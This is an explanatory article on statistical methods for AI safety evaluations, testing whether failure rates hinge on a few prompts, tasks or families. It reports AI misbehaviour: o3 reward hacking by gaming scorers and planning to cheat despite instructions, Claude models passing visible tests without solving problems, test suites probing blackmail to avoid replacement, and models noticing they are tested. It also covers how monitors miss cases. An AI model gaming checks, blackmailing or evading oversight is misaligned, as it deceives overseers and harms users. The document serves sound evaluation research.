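# Testing whether an AI model's measured failure rate depends on a few extreme cases

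## Why the same failure rate can mean different things

A safety evaluation measures how often an AI model does something that its developers or regulators do not want, such as giving instructions for a weapon or deleting files that a user asked it to leave alone. Evaluators send the model a set of prompts, judge each response and report the share of bad ones as the failure rate. This rate is an average, so very different sets of results can have the same failure rate. Evaluators can test how much the rate depends on a few prompts by removing those with the most failures and calculating it again. Statisticians have used versions of this check since the 1970s, and researchers have applied it to rankings of language models since 2025.

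### Prompts, samples and graders

A prompt is the text that evaluators give the model. An agent is a system that uses tools such as a web browser over many steps, and its prompt is usually a task with files or accounts to work on. Evaluators often give the model the same prompt several times, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Each response is one sample, and the full record of one run is a transcript. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments and blocs, uses different terms. Its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) calls a prompt a "test item" and an attempt at it a "trial".

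A grader, which may be a person, a piece of code or another language model, then decides whether the transcript shows the failure. Graders make mistakes. *The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) put 876 harmful requests to four small open models and used Claude 3.5 Haiku to label the responses. Qwen 2.5 7B returned exactly the same text five times for 154 of the requests, but the grader gave the identical texts different labels for nine of them. For Llama 3.1 8B, this happened with one of 643 such requests. Some of the failures an evaluation counts may therefore be grader errors.

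Repeated sampling matters because a model's success rate varies from task to task. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* gives the example of 90% on one task and 50% on another. In a safety test, the corresponding quantity is the elicitation probability, which is the probability that a fixed prompt produces the undesired behaviour when the model answers it again. A single sample shows only whether the behaviour occurred that time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, Broadwater (2026) asked models the same questions up to 100 times each and found that models which looked alike at three samples or fewer could have quite different failure probabilities. Reducing the randomness did not eliminate failures. In Broadwater's calibration run, about 5.5% of outputs failed at temperature zero, against 7.6% at temperature 1.0.

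### Thirty failures, two ways

Two hypothetical evaluations each use 100 prompts and 10 samples per prompt, giving 1,000 outputs each. Both record 30 failures, a failure rate of 3%. In the scattered evaluation, 30 different prompts fail once each. In the concentrated evaluation, three prompts fail all ten times. We then remove the three worst prompts from each evaluation, along with all their samples.

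| | Scattered | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in 1,000 outputs | 30 (3%) | 30 (3%) |
| Prompts with any failure | 30 | 3 |
| Failures after removing the 3 worst prompts | 27 of 970 (2.8%) | 0 of 970 (0%) |

With only one sample per prompt, nobody could have told these two evaluations apart. The concentrated one would have shown three failures in 100, and the scattered one would have shown about three, on different prompts each time it was run.

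If the model had the same 3% elicitation probability on every prompt, ten samples per prompt would leave about 74 prompts with no failures, 23 with one, and three or four with two or more. The scattered evaluation looks much like that, though a little tidier than real data would be, so chance alone could explain it. Chance does not explain the concentrated evaluation, because the probability of a given prompt failing all ten times would be about 6 in ten quadrillion. Something about those three prompts, or about how the grader handles them, is different.

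In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make the same complaint about the accuracy scores that developers publish for agents, and they offer a consistency measure that detects the difference. For each task they take the success rate over repeated runs, *p*, compute (2*p* − 1)², and average the results over all tasks. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. In the scattered evaluation, 70 prompts score 1 and the other 30, with *p* = 0.9, score 0.64, which averages to 0.892. The concentrated evaluation scores exactly 1, even though the model always fails on three of the prompts. The measure therefore separates the two patterns but doesn't show which model is safer.

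### What each pattern suggests

The scattered pattern suggests that the model has a small weakness across much of the test set. Nothing distinguishes the 30 prompts that failed, and another run might produce a partly different 30. A remedy has to be general, such as further training or a filter that checks every output. Lowering the temperature may not help. Larsen found that models made steadier decisions at low temperature but complied with harmful requests least often, 3.0% of the time, at the highest temperature tested. Larsen suspects this is because the answers at that temperature were less coherent.

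Failures concentrated on a few prompts suggest a specific cause. Perhaps safety training missed a topic, or a certain phrasing gets past the model's habit of refusing. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a response to draft guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), argues that developers can target mitigations when failures occur on a fixed, identifiable set of tasks, but not when they move about from run to run. The claim about moving failures seems slightly too strong, since an output filter can work without anyone knowing in advance which prompts are bad. Targeted mitigation can also be too narrow. Three bad prompts in a test of 100 probably represent many similar requests that nobody tested, so training the model to refuse those exact three would fix the test and possibly little else.

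A prompt that fails every time may also be a faulty prompt. Anthropic's engineers say that when a frontier model never passes a task across many attempts, the task is usually broken. For example, the instructions might leave out a file path that the grader expects. They are describing capability tests, and the point applies only loosely to safety tests, where a model can give a harmful answer ten times in ten and each one can be a real failure. It is still a good reason to read the thirty transcripts before drawing any conclusion. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says in a guide mostly about capability tests that summary statistics are insufficient on their own and that evaluators should read transcripts, especially those from failed runs.

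The two patterns also lead to different failure rates in deployment. If the scattered model's users send requests like the test prompts, about 3% of its outputs will fail, almost regardless of the mix. The concentrated model's failure rate will be roughly the share of requests that resemble the three bad prompts. If that share is one in 10,000, failures will be very rare. If the developer sells the model to a trade whose workers often ask such questions, the rate could be 30% or 50%. The concentrated model's 3% in the evaluation reflects only how many prompts of that type the test designers happened to include.

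The distribution of failures also matters when users retry. If a prompt has a 3% chance of failure per attempt, someone who sends it ten times has a 26% chance of at least one failure. Repeating any of the concentrated model's 97 clean prompts gains nothing, as far as ten samples can show, and the other three fail without repetition. Larsen studied 454 pairings of a prompt with a model in which at least one response had complied, and estimated that an attacker would need a median of two attempts to get a harmful answer. With only 20 responses per pairing, the method could not pick up prompts that fail once in a hundred tries, so the median describes prompts that fail more often.

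Real evaluations tend to mix the two patterns, and Larsen's data are an example. Llama 3.1 8B complied outright in 5.9% of its responses, but the compliance rate was 45.9% on the 112 requests that Larsen's keyword search classed as copyright-related. Those requests were about one in eight of the total, so they would account for nearly all the outright compliance. This estimate is rough, because Larsen used two graders, one of them readier to label a response as compliant, and does not say which produced the 45.9%. The model's responses to the same copyright prompt also varied. On 89% of those prompts, no category contained 16 or more of the 20 responses. So the failures cluster by subject but remain unpredictable on any one prompt. Removing the three worst prompts would lower the rate only from 5.9% to about 5.6%, even if the model had complied with them every time, whereas removing the copyright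 group might take it close to zero.

### The question that removal answers

Suppose the evaluators want to know whether the model fails more than 1% of the time. On the full data, it does in both evaluations. Without the three worst prompts, the failure rate is still above 1% in the scattered evaluation, at 2.8%, but not in the concentrated one. Removing the prompts tests whether the conclusion depends on them.

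The test does not show how risky the model is. The 0% that remains in the concentrated evaluation is not an estimate of the model's failure rate, because the evaluators chose which prompts to remove after seeing which ones failed, and a rate calculated that way can only go down. It goes down in the scattered evaluation too, from 3% to 2.8%, and would do so even if the model were equally likely to fail on every prompt. The 970 clean outputs don't show that the remaining prompts are safe either. If the model failed on them 0.3% of the time, 970 outputs would still contain no failures about one time in twenty.

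The failure rate on these 100 prompts can also differ from the rate over all the requests they are meant to represent. In *New Report*, an announcement of its work on statistical models for evaluation, NIST warns that common analyses "conflate different notions of system performance". Suppose the prompts in the concentrated evaluation came from a large pool in which 3% always produce a failure and the rest never do. A random draw of 100 would contain none of the bad prompts about one time in twenty, and six or more about one time in twelve, so two careful teams could report 0% and 6% for the same model. Removing prompts shows that the measured 3% depends on three of them, which is a reason to distrust it as a forecast, but a better estimate requires more prompts of the kind that failed and some idea of how often people will send them.

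### Removing cases without deleting them

In a diagnostic removal, evaluators keep the three prompts in the dataset and 3% as the headline figure, but they also report the 0% failure rate without those prompts and identify which ones they removed. In a deletion, they drop the prompts and publish 0% as the result. The arithmetic is the same, but the diagnostic lets readers see that the finding depends on three prompts and examine them. Readers given only the trimmed result could conclude that the model never fails. A developer trying to meet a release date has an obvious reason to prefer the trimmed version. Deletion can be right when a prompt is broken, but the evidence for that has to come from the prompt, the transcripts and the grading, not from how many failures the prompt produced.

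The diagnostic use is older. It comes from regression, which fits an equation to predict one quantity from others. A single odd observation can pull the fitted line towards itself. In 1977 the statistician R. Dennis Cook introduced a measure of how far the fit moves when one observation is left out. A high value was a reason for the analyst to check that observation or collect more data in that region. *Regression Diagnostics*, a 1980 book by Belsley, Kuh and Welsch, covered how to find influential data.

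Cook's measure drops one observation at a time, but a conclusion can depend on several together. Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical. With 400 observations, there are more than a billion ways to drop four, and testing them all at one second per analysis would take over 33 years. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2021) revived the deletion check in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, first circulated in 2020. Their version uses a fast approximation, known as AMIP, to search for the small subset whose removal changes the result most. In one study of small loans in Mexico, they found that removing just one of the 16,500 observations changed whether the loans appeared to raise or lower household profits.

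Their main reason for asking also applies to AI. The people in a study are never exactly the people a policy will affect, so a result that depends on a handful of them may not hold for the people affected. They therefore advise researchers to keep a result that fails the check, but to treat it as less likely to generalize to somewhat different populations. In *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied the method to leaderboards that rank language models by users' votes. On one leaderboard, removing two of the 57,477 votes changed which model ranked first. Both votes were losses by a leading model, to opponents ranked 43rd and 45th.

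## Choosing what to remove and which conclusion to test

Before removing anything, evaluators choose which conclusion to test and what to remove at each step. Huang and colleagues, for example, tested the conclusion about which model ranked first, and removed individual votes. In a safety evaluation, removing individual transcripts reveals almost nothing about how the failures are distributed, even though a transcript seems like the natural counterpart to a vote.

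### Stating the conclusion as a threshold

Testing a conclusion by removing cases requires a decision threshold, which is the value of the estimate at which the conclusion would change. For "the model fails more than 1% of the time", the threshold is 1%. Removal cannot test a conclusion such as "the model is fairly safe", because there is no defined value at which it stops being true.

The number of cases that must be removed to change a conclusion can also depend on its exact wording. Broderick and colleagues distinguish between an estimate that changes sign, one that loses statistical significance and one that becomes significant in the opposite direction. In the Mexican loan study, removing one household turned an estimated loss of $4.55 per household every two weeks into a gain of $0.40, which was far from statistically significant. They had to remove 15 households to produce a statistically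 significant gain. An evaluator can likewise test whether the failure rate is above 1%, whether the whole confidence interval (the range of rates reasonably compatible with the data) is above 1%, or whether one model fails more often than another.

The threshold should depend on how much harm a wrong decision would do. If one failure does 99 times as much harm as one good answer does good, the model breaks even at a failure rate of 1%. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies similar reasoning to how much evidence a release needs. If releasing an unsafe model would do 100 times as much harm as an unnecessary delay, the developer should release the model only when the odds that it is unsafe are no higher than 1 to 100. If the odds start out even, and "unsafe" means a 1% failure rate and "safe" means 0.5%, the developer needs 915 independent prompts without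 a failure. If both rates are ten times lower, the developer needs 9,204.

Removing failures can only test an alarming conclusion. Suppose a model fails five times in 1,000 outputs and the evaluators conclude that its failure rate is below 1%. Removing failures would lower the rate further. To push it above 1%, they would have to remove more than 500 clean outputs. That large number doesn't show that the conclusion is robust, because the main threat to a reassuring result is a type of prompt that nobody included, and removing outputs cannot reveal it.

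### Why single transcripts say so little

Suppose *k* of *N* transcripts are failures and the threshold is *t*. After the evaluators remove *m* failures, the rate is (*k* − *m*)/(*N* − *m*). This is below *t* once

*m* > (*k* − *tN*)/(1 − *t*).

For 30 failures in 1,000 and a 1% threshold, the right-hand side is 20/0.99, or 20.2, so the removal count is 21. The formula doesn't depend on which prompts the failures came from, so the count is the same in the scattered and concentrated evaluations, and an evaluator could calculate it without reading any transcripts. As a share of all outputs, the removal count is the difference between the measured rate and the threshold, divided by 1 − *t*.

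This happens because every failure in pass/fail data has the same influence. Removing any one of the 30 lowers the rate by about 0.1 percentage points. Household profits vary so much that one household could outweigh thousands of others. Scores on a scale allow only a little more variation than pass/fail results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Haiku 4.5 includes averages over 830 transcripts that a grader scored from 0 to 100%. One transcript can move such an average by at most about 0.12 percentage points.

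Under the formula, the number of removals needed depends on the threshold. An evaluator who already knows that the rate is 3% could choose a threshold of 2.5%, which takes six removals to cross, or 0.5%, which takes 26. Kaur recommends that evaluators register their decision criteria before making a deployment decision, which would prevent them from choosing the threshold after seeing the rate.

If evaluators test the confidence interval instead of the rate and treat all 1,000 outputs as independent, they need to remove only 12 failures before the lower end of the usual 95% interval falls below 1%. This number is also the same for both evaluations, so it doesn't distinguish their structures.

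Removing a fixed fraction of the data is a worse test for failure rates. Broderick and colleagues often ask how far an estimate can move when they drop a set fraction, such as 0.1% or 1%. That makes sense for household profits, but dropping the worst 1% of transcripts reduces any failure rate of 1% or less to zero. Anthropic tested four models on requests that break its usage policy and found overall failure rates of 0.28%, 0.62%, 0.71% and 1.24%. Dropping 1% would reduce the first three to 0% and the last to about 0.24%, whether the failures came from two prompts or two hundred. Dropping 1% of prompts would also reduce the rate to zero if fewer than 1% of them ever produce a failure. Broderick and colleagues also describe a test that finds the smallest number of removals needed to cross the threshold, which at least avoids this problem.

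### Prompts and scenario families

Removing whole prompts does separate the two evaluations. In the concentrated one, the failure rate is still 1.02% after two removals and falls below 1% after three. The scattered one takes 23 removals, slightly more than the 21 needed when removing individual transcripts, because removing a prompt also removes its nine clean outputs.

Evaluators should therefore say what they are counting. Kaur cites the model card for Claude 2, an earlier Anthropic model. The developers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported four cases in which the model gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of the prompts, and removing a single flagged prompt would bring it below 1%. But users receive responses, and nobody can work out the failure rate among the 1,640 responses from the published figures. Kaur also warns about adaptive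 red-teaming, in which an attacker adjusts each message based on the last reply. A hundred messages in one such campaign are a single trial, so evaluators should remove the whole campaign.

Evaluators often write several versions of one scenario, varying the names, the wording or the stakes. A model that fails on one version will probably fail on others, so it is better to remove the whole family of versions together. If the 100 prompts in each evaluation form ten families of ten, the number of families that must be removed to get the failure rate below 1% depends on how the failing prompts are distributed among them.

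| Unit of removal | Scattered | Concentrated |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | 21 | 21 |
| Prompt | 23 | 3 |
| Family, if the failing prompts share as few families as possible | 3 | 1 |
| Family, if the failing prompts are spread evenly | No number is enough | 3 |

If each family in the scattered evaluation contains three failing prompts, every family has a failure rate of 3%. Removing families then does not change the overall rate, which is good evidence of a general weakness. If all 30 failing prompts belong to three families, the weakness only looked general because the evaluators had written each situation ten times. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, groups its tasks into families for a similar reason.

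One suite that Anthropic used on Claude Haiku 4.5 tried to get the model to commit blackmail, attempt a murder or frame someone for financial crimes. It consisted of "many similar variants of three core scenarios". The model often remarked that it might be in a test. Because the variants were so similar, Anthropic suspected that the model had recognised the test even when it didn't say so, and decided not to publish full results. It reported only that the model behaved well almost every time, with a handful of exceptions in which the model may have misunderstood the scenario. A confusing detail would be a likely explanation if those exceptions all came from one scenario and a less convincing one if they came from all three, but readers can't tell where they came from.

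However many variants it included, the suite had far fewer independent units than prompts. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the design effect, 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per family and *ρ* measures how alike the results within a family are, from 0 (no more alike than results from different families) to 1 (identical). Dividing the number of prompts by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With three families and *ρ* = 0.1, 100 variants of each scenario give an effective sample size of about 28, and even a million variants of each would give no more than 30.

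Families matter much more in some tests than in others. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) used a maths benchmark that makes many versions of each problem from a template. In repeated draws of 100 problems from 100 different templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points. With ten problems from each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Templates accounted for about three quarters of the variation in results. Qiu also examined 129 systems on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects, where the project typically accounted for only 3.4% of the variation. Even there, a score from 40 tasks drawn from two projects was only about as precise as one from 26 tasks drawn at random.

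Evaluators should decide which prompts belong together before they look at the failures. Otherwise they can easily define a group to fit the failures. The origin of the prompts is usually the best guide. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) groups each prompt with its paraphrases and every response to any of them. In one of that study's measurements, counting each response separately would have exaggerated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. If there is no record of the prompts' origins, evaluators can group them by meaning. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) does this with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and determines the number of groups from the data.

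Groups found that way may be useful, but they don't show why failures cluster. Qiu divided another maths benchmark into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty, which accounted for much of the variation between draws. When Qiu kept the mix of subjects and difficulty the same in every draw, the problem disappeared. The groups had reflected how hard the questions were, not whether they shared a source. In a safety test, a family could have most of the failures only because it contains the most aggressive prompts.

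Economists have long removed whole groups of observations, which they call clusters. *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) describes software that deletes one cluster at a time and recalculates the result. A large change may mean that the statistical model doesn't fit that cluster or that its data were recorded wrongly. *Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) recommends also looking for clusters with high leverage, which could move the estimate even if they don't. For a plain failure rate, a family's leverage is its share of the outputs. A family with 40 of the 100 prompts deserves attention even if the model never fails on it, because those outputs lower the overall failure rate.

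### Random seeds, graders and models

A random seed is a number that fixes the random choices in a run, so removing a seed means removing one complete pass through the prompts. Each pass has three failures in the concentrated evaluation and would have about three in the scattered one, so removing any one pass leaves the rate near 3%. If one pass had 15 of the 30 failures, chance would be a poor explanation, and the evaluators should check whether that pass used a different temperature, a different version of the model or a tool that had stopped working. If they drew the samples in no particular order, though, the fourth responses to different prompts have nothing in common, and removing them all would show only the effect of chance.

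Removing a grader drops one set of verdicts but keeps all the transcripts. Anthropic used two graders on coding tasks that tempt a model to cheat, for example by writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. A classifier found that Claude Haiku 4.5 cheated on 6% of the tasks, while hidden tests put the rate at 3%, so with a threshold of 5% the conclusion depends on the grader. The choice of grader also changes one of the comparisons between models. Claude Opus 4 cheated more than Claude Opus 4.1 according to the classifier (16% against 14%) but less according to the hidden tests (6% against 7%). These gaps are small enough to be noise, but the twofold difference between graders appears for most of the models. Both graders' figures may be valid, because a classifier that reads code and a test that runs it can detect different kinds of cheating. Checking a few dozen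 of the disputed cases by hand would help more than averaging the two figures.

Many evaluations use only one grader. In Anthropic's behavioural audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 conducted the conversations and graded all 830 transcripts, so removing data can't show how much the scores depend on that model.

When the conclusion is about models in general, such as "current models will blackmail to avoid replacement", the unit to remove is the model. If nearly all the blackmail comes from one developer's models, the finding may be about that developer's training. Studies rarely test enough models to say much about models in general. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) advises researchers with fewer than about five independent models to treat their results as descriptions of those models only. Two versions of the same model are hardly independent,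 so a study of six models from two companies may have fewer than five independent models.

### Clustered standard errors

Evaluators can account for related outputs without removing anything. The standard error of a failure rate is roughly how far the rate would typically move if they repeated the evaluation with a new set of prompts. If all 1,000 outputs were independent, it would be √(0.03 × 0.97/1,000), or 0.54 percentage points, for both 3% evaluations. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends a clustered standard error when questions come in related groups. The same correction applies to repeated answers to one question. It can be written as

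SE = (1/*n*) √[ Σ<sub>c</sub> ( Σ<sub>i</sub> (*s*<sub>ic</sub> − *s̄*) )² ],

where *n* is the number of outputs, *s*<sub>ic</sub> is 1 if output *i* in cluster *c* is a failure and 0 if not, and *s̄* is the overall rate. The deviations are added up within each cluster before squaring. Failures on the same prompt therefore reinforce one another, while a failure among nine clean outputs partly cancels out.

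In the concentrated evaluation, the average prompt has 0.3 failures. Each of the three bad prompts has ten, a deviation of 9.7, and each of the other 97 deviates by −0.3. The squared deviations add up to 291, so the standard error is √291/1,000, or 1.71 percentage points. In the scattered evaluation, 30 prompts deviate by 0.7 and 70 by −0.3. The squared deviations add up to 21, which gives a standard error of 0.46 points. This is a little below 0.54 because the failures are spread more evenly than they would be by chance.

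The concentrated figure of 1.71 is exactly what 100 prompts with one sample each would give. Sampling each prompt ten times showed which prompts caused the failures, but did not make the 3% estimate more precise. The 95% interval, taken as 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, runs from 2.1% to 3.9% in the scattered evaluation and from −0.3% to 6.3% in the concentrated one, so only the scattered evaluation supports the conclusion that the model fails more than 1% of the time.

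The correction is often large. Miller found that the clustered standard error for Anthropic's models was three times the ordinary one on a reading test with several questions about each passage, but only 10% larger on another reading test. Miller advises evaluators to publish the number of clusters next to the number of questions. *evalci* (2026), a free software library, includes clustered standard errors for repeated samples, so the calculation needs little extra work.

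Clustered standard errors and removal lead to the same conclusion about these two evaluations, but they won't always. With 10,000 prompts, of which 300 always fail, the standard error shrinks to 0.17 percentage points and the 3% failure rate looks very secure. Evaluators could still bring the rate below 1% by removing 203 prompts, or about 2% of them, and that percentage would barely change with an even larger sample. More data reduces sampling error but doesn't make a conclusion less dependent on a small fraction of the cases, a point Broderick and colleagues also make about regression.

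### When there are few clusters

The interval includes −0.3%, which is impossible for a failure rate and points to a weakness in the method. Miller's intervals rely on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent observations follow a bell curve. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many evaluations are too small to rely on this theorem. They simulated evaluations with known success rates and counted how often each type of interval contained the true rate. With 100 independent questions, the standard 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time. When the questions came in clusters, both the ordinary and the clustered intervals were unreliable for small samples.

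The method that worked at every size was a Bayesian model in which each cluster has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution. Bowyer and colleagues gave this model an advantage by generating their data from it, but they report that Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than standard ones when they changed the assumptions. Their default also treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely before seeing any data, which is an odd assumption for a safety test in which failures are normally rare.

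The conclusion can depend on which confidence interval evaluators use. Since each prompt in the concentrated evaluation either always fails or never does, evaluators can treat the results as three failures in 100 prompts. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for independent questions, runs from 1.03% to 8.5%. The Clopper-Pearson interval, which they consider too cautious, runs from 0.6% to 8.5%. Only the Wilson interval lies entirely above the threshold, and just barely. Since both formulas are respectable, this result is not a firm basis for a release decision.

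Standard errors can be too small when there are only a few families. If every prompt belongs to one family, the deviations in Miller's formula add up to zero, so the standard error is zero. Resampling whole families fails for the same reason. When Qiu resampled whole projects from SWE-bench Verified, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with two projects and never with one.

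Qiu's remedy is to use earlier results to estimate how much sources differ from each other, then widen the interval to match. This brought coverage for single-attempt scores back to between 93% and 98%. The earlier results have to cover more sources than the new evaluation does. For a suite like the one Anthropic ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, data from older models on the same three scenarios would not be enough, because they contain no information about how a model behaves in a fourth scenario.

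## Removing the worst cases one at a time

Once evaluators have chosen the decision threshold and the unit of removal, a short script can run the rest of the test.

1. Calculate the failure rate on all the data.
2. Leave out one unit, recalculate the rate and put the unit back. Do this for every unit.
3. Remove the unit whose absence lowered the rate most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remaining data until no failures are left.
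5. Plot the failure rate against the number of units removed. This plot is the removal curve.
6. Record the removal count, which is the number of removals it took to get below the threshold, and list the units by name.

Removing cases until the failure rate reaches zero, even after it has crossed the threshold, lets readers look up the removal count for any threshold, so evaluators gain nothing by choosing a convenient one. Recalculating after each removal matters less for a plain failure rate than for more complicated estimates, where one extreme case can hide another, which statisticians call masking.

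The two hypothetical evaluations, each with 30 failures in 1,000 outputs, have very different curves. In the concentrated one, the failure rate drops from 3% to 2%, then 1%, then zero. In the scattered one, it is still 2.2% after ten removals and reaches zero only after 30.

### Reward hacking by o3

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (June 2025) reports counts that suit this procedure. Reward hacking means getting a high score by gaming the scorer instead of doing the task. METR looked for it in runs of OpenAI's o3 on two sets of tasks: RE-Bench, which covers AI research engineering, and HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks. It found 39 cases in 128 runs on RE-Bench (about 30%) and eight in 1,087 runs on HCAST (0.7%), and all 47 cases came from just five tasks.

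METR reported the two sets separately. Pooling them gives a rate of 3.9%, which falls as follows when the tasks are removed in order.

| Task removed | Reward hacks on that task | Reward hacks left | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 47 of 1,215 | 3.9% |
| Optimize LLM Foundry | 21 of 21 | 26 of 1,194 | 2.2% |
| Scaffolding for Rust Codecontest | 12 of 28 | 14 of 1,166 | 1.2% |
| Number List Steganography | 6 of 18 | 8 of 1,148 | 0.7% |
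| Optimize a Kernel | 6 of 24 | 2 of 1,124 | 0.2% |
| File Recovery | 2 of 6 | 0 of 1,118 | 0% |

With a threshold of 1%, the removal count is three. Optimize LLM Foundry accounted for 45% of the cases but less than 2% of the runs. Removing one transcript at a time would take 36 steps, and this number again depends only on the totals.

The order of removal is less certain than the count. Number List Steganography and Optimize a Kernel had six cases each. Steganography comes first only because it had fewer clean runs, which made its rate higher by less than a hundredth of a percentage point. One more case on the kernel task would have reversed their order.

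The removal count depends on what is removed at each step. METR notes that Number List Steganography is a family of several tasks and that o3 cheated on more than one of them, so removing the whole family in one step makes the cheating look slightly more concentrated than removing its tasks one at a time would. Removing whole suites gives a removal count of one, because the cheating rate on HCAST alone is already below 1%.

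The 3.9% depends on how many runs METR did on each suite. RE-Bench made up about a tenth of the total, and if the two suites had counted equally, the pooled rate would have been about 16%. The useful finding is therefore the difference between the suites, for which METR offers three possible explanations. On RE-Bench, o3 could see the entire scoring function, which made it easier to bypass and may have prompted the model to consider cheating. The RE-Bench tasks may also be harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolding, the software that lets a model act as an agent. If the visible scorer is the cause, the rate in real use depends on how often people let an agent see how they will check its work. Programmers often do, since the tests usually sit in the same folder as the code.

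Adding instructions to the worst task's prompt made little difference to how often o3 planned to cheat. METR ran Optimize LLM Foundry 20 times with the original prompt and 20 times with each of four added instructions, such as a plain request not to cheat. This time METR counted only whether o3 described a plan to cheat in its first response, which it did in 80% of runs with the original prompt and in 70% to 95% with the additions. A particular phrase in the prompt therefore probably doesn't explain why o3 cheated in all 21 of the earlier runs.

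These counts come from an early version of o3, though METR saw similar results with the version that OpenAI released. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested newer frontier models in eight settings, some of which involved no coding, and found that all of the models exploited flaws in how the tasks were specified. Every setting gave the model an opportunity to cheat, so cheating will tend to show up in more places than in a suite where most tasks offer no such opportunity. The difference from METR's results may therefore have as much to do with the tasks as with the models.

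### Unequal inspection

METR searched some runs more thoroughly than others. On RE-Bench, its staff first looked for unusually high scores, because successful cheating raises the score. This led them to three tasks, and they read all 73 runs of those. They read the 55 runs of the other tasks only if the score looked suspicious. Reading every run of the three tasks uncovered far more cases of cheating than the high scores had, because many attempts failed. METR therefore probably missed any failed attempts on the other tasks.

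A single successful cheat could therefore trigger a full search of a task, while a task with five failed attempts might get no search. This makes the cheating look more concentrated than it was.

Many HCAST tasks are scored pass or fail, so checking for high scores doesn't work on them. For these, METR had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, flag suspicious transcripts and then reviewed those by hand. METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs of an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (New). Both methods found the same two cases, the monitoring model alone found two more, and the high-score check alone found one more.

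The monitor found four cases and the high-score check found three, with two in common. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many animals they failed to catch. Here the same method suggests a total of 4 × 3/2 = 6 cases, of which the monitor found about two thirds. However, the numbers are tiny, and the calculation assumes that the two methods miss cases independently, which is doubtful because both could miss the same subtle ones. METR warns that its counts may be a significant underestimate.

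If the monitor also caught two thirds of the cases on HCAST, it missed about four. If those four were on tasks outside the five, 12 cases in 1,148 runs would remain after three removals. That is a rate of 1.05%, so the removal count would rise to four. With 12 missed cases on those other tasks, the rate would still be above 1% after all five were removed (12 in 1,118 runs). Twelve is not many, given that METR read most of those runs only if something drew attention to them.

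Evaluators can avoid this problem by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts from every task. They can also draw the removal curve using only cases found by a method applied to every task, which takes less work but gives a lower count.

METR also had to decide what to count as reward hacking. It included o3's frequent searches on the Rust task for answers that the model wrongly believed were available, but it acknowledges that this may not be cheating. If METR had excluded all 12 cases on that task, the removal count would have been two. METR left another RE-Bench task, Restricted MLM, out of its totals because models often broke the rules about which operations they could use, and METR couldn't tell whether they were cheating or had forgotten the instructions. The exclusion is reasonable, but it means that the 3.9% already reflects one removal.

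### How much concentration chance produces

Even if a model is equally likely to fail on every prompt, it will by chance fail more often on some than on others, and the procedure removes those prompts first. Evaluators therefore need to know how concentrated the failures would be by chance alone.

Evaluators can use a simulation to estimate how many failures the worst three prompts would have by chance. They give every prompt the model's overall failure rate, draw as many samples per prompt as in the real evaluation, and count the failures on the three prompts that fail most. They repeat this a few thousand times. With 100 prompts, ten samples each and a 3% failure rate, the worst three prompts have an average of about six failures out of an expected 30, and they have eight or more only about 4% of the time.

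Each run of the simulation has to use its own worst three prompts. Three prompts chosen in advance would have only about one failure between them. Evaluators who compared their worst three with that figure would see six failures instead of one and report a cluster that luck alone can explain.

In the concentrated evaluation, the worst three prompts have all 30 failures, about five times as many as expected by chance. In the scattered evaluation, the worst three have three failures, about half as many as expected by chance. Evaluators can also plot the simulated removal curve next to the real one. On the simulated curve, the rate falls from 3% to about 2.5% after three removals and drops below 1% after about 19. The real rate drops below 1% after 23 removals in the scattered evaluation and after three in the concentrated one.

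When units differ in size, as METR's tasks do, shuffling is easier. Evaluators keep the number of runs on each task fixed, randomly reassign the observed failures among all the runs, and repeat the removal procedure on each shuffled dataset. METR's data had 47 failures in 1,215 runs, so the task Optimize LLM Foundry, with 21 runs, would get fewer than one failure on average after shuffling, compared with the 21 it actually had.

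File Recovery is much less convincing because it had only two cases in six runs, even though that is the same share as for Number List Steganography. If HCAST consisted of 181 tasks with six runs each, and o3 cheated at the same 0.7% rate on all of them, at least one task would have two or more cases about 13% of the time. Six cases in 18 runs would be extraordinarily unlikely at that rate. An evaluator with limited time should investigate the steganography tasks first and run File Recovery more often before looking for an explanation.

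Prompts nearly always differ in how likely they are to cause a failure, so with enough samples, failures in almost any evaluation will be more concentrated than in the simulation. The size of the gap therefore matters more than whether it is statistically significant. Reporting that the worst three prompts have 30 failures, where six would be expected by chance, is more useful to a reader than a p-value.

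### When failures have severity scores

A failure count treats all failures as equally bad. This loses little information about the cheating METR saw, which it describes as "relatively benign (if annoying)". But an agent that deletes a customer's database does much more damage than one that deletes a temporary file, so evaluators may want to average a severity score instead.

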